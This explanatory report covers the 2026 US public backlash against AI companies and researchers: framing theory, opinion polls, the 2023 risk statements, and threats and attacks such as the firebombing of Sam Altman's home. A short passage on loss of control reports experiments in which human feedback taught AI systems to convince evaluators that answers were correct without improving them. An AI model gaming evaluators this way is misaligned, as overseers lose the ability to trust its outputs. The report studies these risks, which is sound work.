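# Public backlash against AI researchers and the framing of AI risk in politics and the news media

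## What is a backlash against AI researchers, and what does it mean to frame a risk?

The public backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is a widespread and partly organised hostile reaction to the technology and the people who make it. It has included votes, protests, threats and arson. Most of the evidence about it comes from the United States, where AI became an election issue in 2026. AI companies, or developers, are firms such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) that build advanced AI systems. AI researchers do technical work on AI in companies, universities or non-profits. AI safety advocates campaign for limits on AI because they fear severe harm. Their opponents often call them "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe.

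### Kinds of hostility and their targets

In April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Later that month, The New Republic's commentary *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) grouped the attack with gunfire at a councilman's home in Indianapolis, gleeful comments on social media, opinion polls and cancelled plans for data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. The commentary treated all of these as signs of the same public hostility toward the industry. But if the two attacks are counted together, the list covers four different things, and a person can take part in any one of them without the others.

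Unfavourable opinion is what people report in polls, and reporting it takes little effort. The New Republic cited a Gallup survey in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22 to 31 percent. Political opposition involves lawful action, such as voting, petitioning or donating to a campaign, and only partly overlaps with unfavourable opinion. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, even though the Republican president backed the facilities.

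Personal hostility targets a particular person. It includes insults, harassment and the pleasure that some social media users seemed to take in the two April attacks. Violence and serious threats of violence are crimes, and polls cannot show how many people are close to committing them. The two attacks had different apparent motives. The man police arrested over the Altman attack had written a manifesto about AI as a threat to human existence. Whoever shot at the house of the councilman, Ron Gibson, left a note reading "No Data Centers" after Gibson had supported a data center project in his district. The magazine borrowed the term "AI populism" from the journalist Jasmine Sun, who uses it for a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", pushed onto an unwilling public by out-of-touch billionaires. The term arguably fits the shooting better than the arson.

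A backlash may target the technology itself, the companies, their chief executives, researchers, data centers or AI safety advocates. Data centers draw a large share of the anger partly because they are among the few parts of AI development that anyone can see and touch, as Nazzaro and Frazin point out in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told them that the buildings stand for voters' fear of losing their jobs and for rising energy prices. The ballot therefore does not show whether a vote against a data center expresses a view of AI, of an electricity bill or of large technology firms in general.

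AI safety advocates and their political allies also face hostility from people who want fewer restrictions on AI development. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), a political committee spent over $8 million to keep Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who had backed AI regulation, out of Congress. Most of its money came from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic supplied half of the donations to a rival group that wants more government oversight, so anger at "the AI industry" is directed at firms that are spending against each other.

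Hostility toward researchers is harder to isolate because some researchers run companies. In its list of signatories to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, labels Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, as "AI Scientists". It places Altman under "Other Notable Figures". The New Republic described no hostility toward anyone who does technical work without running a company. Anger at executives does not show how the public feels about the much larger number of people who work in laboratories and universities.

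### Framing and agenda-setting

What people object to about AI, whether data centers, billionaires or a machine that might kill everyone, depends partly on how others have described it to them. Communication scholars study this as framing. In a widely used definition from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient in a text, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The selection promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement, a remedy, or some combination of these. Entman's example was the cold-war frame in American foreign news. Reporters presented certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side. What a text omits matters as much as what it includes, because people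 do not know enough about most political subjects to supply a missing cause or remedy themselves.

Entman illustrated the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Program A would save 200 for certain. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also averages 200 saved. 72 percent chose A. Other participants saw the same options described as a certainty that 400 would die, or a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of them chose the certain option.

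That experiment changed only the words and kept the facts identical, but political frames usually change more than the wording. Entman's other example, a survey on AIDS, is closer to them. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Someone who reads about AI and electricity prices learns different things from someone who reads about AI and extinction, so if their opinions then diverge, the cause may be the information rather than the presentation. Entman also warned that a frame in a text will not necessarily affect its readers, since they bring frames of their own.

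Agenda-setting is a different effect, the media's influence on which issues people think about. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw tested this idea on the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote, to name the key issues regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also measured how prominently nine newspapers, magazines and television networks covered each issue. The correlation between the voters' emphasis on the issues and the media's was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

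That correlation appears to rest on very few points, since the paper's breakdown of the coverage lists only five main issues. It also compares voters as a group with the media as a group. McCombs and Shaw wrote that it did not prove the media had set the agenda. Editors could have been following their readers, though the two scholars thought this less likely, because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four came from Chapel Hill.

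Studies of agenda-setting use "salience" for the weight a person gives an issue, as distinct from their opinion on it. In an NBC News exit poll that Nazzaro and Frazin reported, for example, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, but only 23 percent called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress. Heavier coverage of AI might raise the second number without changing the first. The line between agenda-setting and framing has blurred over time. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how researchers moved from the prominence of issues to the prominence of particular attributes of an issue, which is close to what Entman meant by a frame.

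### Two statements of 2023

A one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023 illustrates Entman's four parts. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and sets that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The problem is human extinction, with no mention of lost jobs or false information. The cause is "AI" in the abstract, with no mention of any company or anyone's decisions. The judgement is expressed by "should" and by the comparison, which puts AI among dangers that most readers already take seriously. The only remedy is "mitigating", which could mean a treaty, a research grant or a company's own tests, and the statement doesn't specify who should do it.

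A frame this thin could attract a very mixed group of signers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were building the systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign. It also called for action on harms that people were already suffering, which the statement itself did not mention. Journalists could fill in what the statement left out differently. The full headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. In that frame, the problem becomes companies advertising the power of their products by calling them dangerous, rather than extinction.

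Two months earlier, another non-profit had published a much fuller frame. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It blamed an "out-of-control race" between developers and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". It proposed that the pause be public and verifiable, that governments impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one, and that outside experts oversee safety rules. More than 31,000 people have signed. Nine days after publication, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

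The letter's central argument is a series of four questions about machines that spread propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. A reader could sign because of any one of these risks, but they have different causes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Three families of risk

The fullest review of that evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts, chaired by Bengio, wrote for governments using research from before December 2025. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, meaning the effects of wide deployment on society. People more often divide them in public debate into harms already under way, deliberate misuse, and loss of control.

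Many present harms arise unintentionally from ordinary use. AI systems invent facts, write faulty code and give bad advice. Tens of millions of people use "AI companion" apps, and a small share of them show increased loneliness. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Studies from the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, while others found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. One study found that within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Data centers also have local costs, although some of the figures are forecasts, such as a projection cited by The New Republic that household electricity rates in Virginia could rise by up to 25 percent by 2030.

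Deliberate misuse requires a person with a harmful purpose and a system capable enough to help. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no reliable totals because systematic data are scarce. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers also use AI to break into computers, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The risk from biological weapons is more uncertain. Several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. It is unclear how far the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment would still stop that novice.

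Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct them. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Developers train a system by rewarding it, and the reward may only approximate what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The danger would depend on a system's abilities and on what its operators gave it access to, such as power grids, bank accounts or the internet. The experts judged that the systems they had reviewed lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, and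 that nobody could yet tell whether today's faults would lead to it.

Extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people, is the most extreme of these risks, but it is not the same as loss of control. A system could escape human control and do limited damage, and a person could use a system that follows instructions to make a weapon that kills on a vast scale. The New Republic summarised one of the warnings from Altman and Amodei as AI exterminating humanity with a biological super-weapon, which leaves open whether a person or a machine decides to use it. Readers who imagine a terrorist using the weapon will probably want different laws from those who imagine an AI acting against human instructions.

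### From open letters to the midterm elections

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes its call for a pause.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes its sentence on extinction.
- November 2023: governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
- January 2025: the first *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- Autumn 2025: the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.
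- December 2025: Leading the Future releases its first advertisements about candidates, one of them against Bores, as reported by Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.
- April 2026: an attacker targets Altman's home.
- Spring 2026: Bores loses his primary.
- June 2026: Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC in favour of regulation, launches to counter the industry's groups, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.
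- November 2026: Democrats win control of Congress in midterm elections in which opposition to data centers helped shape key races, as described by Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

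## How hostile is the public to AI and to the people who build it?

Most Americans worry about AI, and nearly two-thirds think it is developing too fast. Pollsters with different methods and sponsors keep finding this, so there is little doubt that the public is uneasy. Hostility is harder to measure because only some polls ask about anger or the motives of AI companies, and few ask about technical researchers.

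In the best-known surveys, the Pew Research Center asked people what effect they expected AI to have, and Gallup asked how they felt about it. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 percent of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of AI experts. Gallup surveyed 1,572 members of Generation Z between 24 February and 4 March 2026 (Route Fifty, *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence*, 2026). Besides the rise in anger that The New Republic cited, the share who felt excited had fallen in a year from 36 to 22 percent, and the share who felt hopeful from 27 to 18 percent (Axios, *Gen Z's fading AI hype*, 2026).

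In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published in October 2026, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). On the pace of development, 64 percent said "too fast", 27 percent said it was about right and 8 percent said "too slow". Someone could hold all of these majority views without feeling hostile to anybody. Many people who build AI also want it to stay under human control.

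### Concern since 2021

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked Americans almost the same question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In its survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent were equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who were more concerned was 38 percent in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It reached 52 percent by August 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. General concern therefore rose well before the attacks and election campaigns of 2026 and did not rise further with them.

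Public opinion did worsen on other measures. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March 2026. Fifty-five percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Seventy percent expected it to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent. Pew found a smaller change over a longer period, with the share expecting fewer jobs rising from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. Pew's question about concern may also miss some of the change, because it records whether concern or excitement is stronger, but not how strong either is. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer in 2026 even if they had become much more alarmed.

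*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, compares the views of about 1,300 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 with those of about 1,300 surveyed in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, it measures change more directly than surveys of different people would. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent.

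Some pollsters find a less gloomy public. In polling of voters for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, 42 percent thought AI would be more helpful in the future and 39 percent more harmful. The share who said AI worried them had fallen over three years but was still around four in ten.

### How the question changes the answer

Two polls from 2026 show how much the level of concern they find depends on the wording of the question. In March, Quinnipiac asked "How concerned are you about AI" and offered four answers, from very concerned to not concerned at all. Eighty percent were concerned, with 38 percent very concerned and 42 percent somewhat concerned. In June, Pew asked about both excitement and concern, and its figure for concern was 52 percent. A journalist could truthfully report either number as the share of Americans who are concerned about AI.

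The two results fit together once the answer options are taken into account. Quinnipiac asked about excitement separately, and 35 percent said they were very or somewhat excited. Since 80 and 35 add up to 115, at least 15 percent of the sample must have been both concerned and excited. Pew made people weigh the two feelings against each other and gave them a middle answer, which 37 percent took. If those people also have some concern, the Pew total rises to 89 percent, close to Quinnipiac's 80. On the other side, Quinnipiac's 35 percent with some excitement shrink to Pew's 9 percent in whom excitement is the stronger feeling. Concern is therefore nearly universal, but it dominates in only about half the population. (The comparison isn't perfect. Quinnipiac asked about "AI" in general by telephone, while Pew asked about its growing use in daily life, mostly online.)

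Two earlier polls, taken only weeks apart, show the same effect. In July 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a new think tank that favours caution about AI, commissioned a poll of 1,001 voters. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 62 percent were somewhat or mostly concerned and 21 percent somewhat or mostly excited. Pew's next poll, which ran from 31 July to 6 August, found 52 percent concerned and 10 percent excited, with 36 percent in the middle.

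Polls on whether AI will do good or harm have the same problem. NBC News found that 57 percent of registered voters thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, a majority similar to Quinnipiac's 55 percent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and the Annenberg center let people say that good and bad effects would balance, and neither found a majority expecting harm.

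| Poll, 2026 | What people judged | Good (%) | Harm (%) | Both equally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February, 5,119 adults | Society, next 20 years | 16 | 40 | 31 |
| Pew Research Center, February, same adults | Themselves, next 20 years | 23 | 31 | 27 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July, 1,320 adults | The United States, next 10 years | 18 | 39 | 35 |
| Quinnipiac University, March, 1,397 adults | Their day-to-day lives | 34 | 55 | no such answer |
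| NBC News, in The Washington Times, February–March, 1,000 voters | Costs against benefits | 34 | 57 | none reported |

The pessimists outnumber the optimists in every row. Both groups grow when a poll offers no middle answer, so a headline about what "most Americans" believe may depend on that missing option. Questions about speed seem less sensitive to the choice of answers. In Pew's February poll, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, against the 64 percent in the October poll, even though Pew also offered "not sure" and 16 percent chose it. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the figure at 71 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

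Anger about AI is much less common than concern, even in Gen Z, the generation whose anger has attracted the most attention. Gallup found that 31 percent of Gen Zers were angry about AI, while 78 percent of Gen Z adults told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned. Gallup's sample included people as young as 14, but that small difference could hardly account for a gap of 47 points. Anger is closer than concern to what people usually mean by hostility, but Gallup's figure covers only one generation and measures anger about the technology, not at any person or firm.

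Questions about AI companies bring out suspicions that questions about AI do not. In NBC's poll, 46 percent of voters viewed AI negatively and 26 percent positively. Between 13 and 15 May, CBS News (2026) asked adults whether "AI companies and developers" were encouraging the use of AI for each of four purposes. Seventy-eight percent said they were doing so to give themselves more power, and 78 percent to replace human workers. But 71 percent also said they were doing so to make scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent to make tasks easier. Each item was a yes-or-no question, and the two answers always add up to 100 percent, so people with no view of the companies' motives seem to have had no way to say so. The phrase "companies and developers" also doesn't distinguish executives such as Sam Altman from programmers, so we can't tell which of them people had in mind.

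Asking people to choose between political parties has a similar effect. In an April 2026 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 51 percent said Democrats would handle AI better, 46 percent said Republicans, and 3 percent named neither (Fox News, 2026). Yet few Americans in the October poll thought either party had an advantage on AI, and voters in NBC's poll trusted neither to deal with it adequately. Many of the voters who picked a party in the Fox poll were probably choosing the one they disliked less.

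### Experts and the public

The largest gaps in opinion about AI are between the public and specialists, but the figures that circulate about them date from 2024. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 73 percent of experts and 23 percent of the public as positive about AI's effect on jobs. The figures were 69 and 21 percent for the economy, and 84 and 44 percent for medical care. All of them come from the two surveys by McClain and colleagues, who questioned 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October of that year. This was before Donald Trump's second election victory and well before the backlash of 2026.

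McClain and colleagues found the 50-point gap when they asked whether AI would have a positive impact on how people do their jobs. When they asked about the number of jobs instead, 64 percent of the public and 39 percent of the experts expected fewer, a gap half as large. The experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62 percent expecting fewer jobs, compared with 33 percent of the public.

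The results also depend on who counts as an expert. Pew built its list from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, some of which covered policy, ethics or social science, and invited those who lived in the United States. Because nobody knows the make-up of the profession, Pew could not weight the answers, and they represent only the people who replied. Their views differed by gender and workplace. Sixty-three percent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 percent of the women. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

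One explanation for the gap is that the public knows less about AI. The Stanford report offers some support, citing a Forecasting Research Institute comparison of public and expert predictions about what AI would be able to do. The predictions matched in only 9 percent of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71 percent of the time. But people who underestimate AI might be expected to fear it less, and in Quinnipiac's poll, those who said they knew more about it reported both more concern and more excitement. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 50 percent were very concerned and 44 percent were excited, compared with 31 percent and 12 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

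A different explanation is that experts expect to gain. McClain and colleagues found that 76 percent of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, while 24 percent of the public expected to benefit and 43 percent expected to be harmed. Both explanations could be true, but neither would predict how much the two groups agree about regulation. About six in ten adults and 56 percent of experts worried more that the government would do too little than that it would do too much.

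### Trust in AI researchers

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has polled Americans about AI scientists themselves. In November 2023 it asked half of a national panel about "scientists" and the other half about "climate scientists". In February 2024 it asked the half that had judged "scientists" about "scientists working on artificial intelligence" (*ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023*, 2024). These respondents therefore judged the two groups months apart rather than comparing them in a single sitting.

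In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues used this panel's answers from 2023 to 2025 to compare opinions of different scientists. They combined five judgements: whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, whether they correct their errors, and whether their work brings benefits. People rated AI scientists worse than both scientists in general and climate scientists, although opinions of AI scientists were less politically divided. According to ScienceBlog, the main reason for the worse ratings was a widespread belief that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences.

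This lack of confidence is milder than hostility. The data also end in 2025, before the attack on Altman's home. Respondents may not have had laboratory researchers in mind, since many Americans seem to have only a vague idea of who makes AI. When McClain and colleagues asked whether the people who design AI take the views of various groups into account, about four in ten adults or more were unsure. Claims that the public is hostile to AI researchers in particular are therefore inferred from its distrust of companies and its fears about the technology.

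### Age, party and country

Pew's overall figure stayed at 52 percent because two large shifts cancelled each other out. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 percent. Figures for single age groups are less precise than the total, but Pew's February poll and the Annenberg surveys also found the youngest adults the most pessimistic about AI's effect on the country or society. Young adults use AI more, and YouGov (2026) found that in February 2026 they were more likely than older people to trust it. Their pessimism may have more to do with work. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81 percent of Gen Z adults expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57 percent of the oldest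 generation.

Pew had found Republicans more worried about AI than Democrats since 2021, but a June 2025 survey found the parties about equally worried, with 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats more concerned than excited (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). In 2026 Democrats were more worried on several measures. In a Quinnipiac poll, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans said they were very concerned, and in the October poll about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

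Who holds power probably explains some of that reversal. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under a Republican president, Pew found that 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats felt that way. Opinions of companies have also split by party. The overall share with little or no confidence in them stayed at 59 percent, but it rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats and fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans. Dror Walter, who led the study of AI scientists, said that AI was not politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". That was a fair reading of data from 2023 to 2025, but the later polls suggest that it is becoming less true.

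People in other countries are generally more hopeful about AI. The Stanford report describes a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2025. Fifty-nine percent agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 percent said such products and services made them nervous. People in North America and Europe tended to be less excited and more nervous, while those in China and Indonesia were the most excited. But between 2022 and 2025 the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. Sixty-seven percent of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60 percent of people in India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria and South Korea expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed. Americans were also the least likely to trust their own government to regulate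 AI responsibly, at 31 percent compared with an average of 54 percent. These figures predate the events of 2026, so they cannot show whether a similar backlash has developed elsewhere.

### What people fear, and why they use AI anyway

The Annenberg center asked people whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on each of 13 areas over the next ten years. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69 percent expected a negative effect, followed by children's safety online at 61 percent, jobs at 58 percent, and the accuracy of news and information online at 51 percent. Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57 percent to 16. The pollsters chose the areas, so the results don't show which worries people would have raised themselves. The center asked about some areas in the winter and others in the summer, so small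 differences between areas are unreliable.

People worry more about AI's effect on jobs in general than on their own. Seventy percent of Quinnipiac's sample expected fewer job opportunities overall, but only 30 percent of those with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete, up from 21 percent a year before. In the Annenberg survey, 38 percent expected AI to affect their household utility costs badly and 26 percent were unsure, which is less concern than the opposition to data centers might suggest. Electricity costs seem to matter most when a project is close by, since 72 percent of Quinnipiac respondents who opposed a data center in their community gave them as a reason.

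Fear of extinction is the hardest of these worries to measure. In the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's poll of July 2023, about three in four Democrats and Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. But people can believe this without thinking it likely or caring much about it now. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a survey of 2,051 adults conducted between 16 and 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Most preferred to slow AI down. Very few wanted to stop it altogether, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

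Whether people worry more about losing control of AI or about the economy again depends on whether they have to choose. Respondents to the October poll rated several goals for the government, and they gave human control and the protection of workers about equal importance. When the Foundation for American Innovation asked voters which worried them more, economic disruption or AI falling out of human control, they leaned toward the economy. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film "Terminator" to the Associated Press, but his first concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

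Meanwhile, more people are using AI. In Pew's February poll, 49 percent of adults said they used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share using AI every day for personal activities rose from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025. The growth may not be steady, since the Annenberg center found that the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 percent in the preceding winter to 21 percent in summer 2026. Trust has not grown along with use, and only 21 percent told Quinnipiac that they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, about the same as in 2025.

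People can reasonably use a tool that they expect to do harm. In Pew's sample, 30 percent said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. That benefit is immediate, while the harms people expect fall mostly on society and over many years. People also distinguish between asking AI for help and letting it decide. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April, 23 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64 percent trusted it not much or not at all. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 percent still wanted a combination of AI and a human.

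Regular users view AI more favorably overall. In the Annenberg center's summer survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of heavy users. This does not show that using AI improves people's opinion of it, because those who already like it are probably quicker to take it up. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* reported that even daily users in Gen Z had not become more positive over the year. Experience also seems to make no difference to two of the most common worries. Among heavy users, 57 percent expected AI to be bad for jobs and 69 percent expected it to be bad for privacy, compared with 58 and 68 percent of non-users.

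## What threats and attacks have people in AI faced, and are warnings of danger to blame?

Most of the face-to-face hostility toward people in AI has been lawful. Audiences booed commencement speeches by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, at the University of Arizona and by Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, at the University of Central Florida, according to Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed*. Protesters have gathered outside AI companies' headquarters in San Francisco and on Capitol Hill in Washington. Some campaigners accept arrest as part of protesting. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the San Francisco group Stop AI, held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay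 away from OpenAI's premises.

Threats and violence are rarer, and the facts are harder to establish. Much of what the public knows about them comes from criminal complaints, police records and company statements, which contain allegations and suspicions.

### A lockdown at OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told the police that Sam Kirchner, aged 27, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". Kirchner had founded Stop AI with Reichstadter in 2024. Both men had earlier belonged to PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns lawfully to halt work on the most advanced AI systems. Holly Elmore, who runs its separate US organisation, told Goldman that she had expelled them because they wanted to engage in civil disobedience.

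WIRED reported that OpenAI sent staff three photographs of the suspect on Slack and told them to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of the security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity". Hours earlier, the suspect had posted online that he no longer belonged to Stop AI.

The allegation of a threat is based on what the callers told the police. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent. According to Goldman, Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, in a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing in mid-April 2026, so no court had tested the allegations against him.

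### The attacks of April 2026

A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the house of Indianapolis councilman Ron Gibson, apparently out of anger over a data center rather than fear of what AI systems might do.

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, a person threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It landed on a metal gate and started a small fire, but nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, according to the federal complaint, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

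The document is the main evidence of motive. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes passages from it about AI and "our impending extinction". In another passage, Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example. Prosecutors say he was also carrying the names and addresses of AI executives.

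State prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, among other crimes, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life". Federal prosecutors brought separate charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law.

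His lawyers have disputed his intent more than his actions. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes Diamond Ward, his public defender, calling the case "a property crime at best". Attempted murder requires intent to kill. The alleged threats in the document and at the headquarters support the prosecutors on intent, while the defence can point out that the bottle hit a gate and injured nobody.

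Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. On 8 July, after he asked for more time, a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026). The court would decide at that hearing whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial, and no jury had yet considered it.

It is also not certain that he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a police search for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, in the north of the state, and returned to the same hotel the next day. The authorities have not said why he went to Redding. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him. The caller may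 have been a friend who knew nothing about any plan, and the police had not publicly identified her by June.

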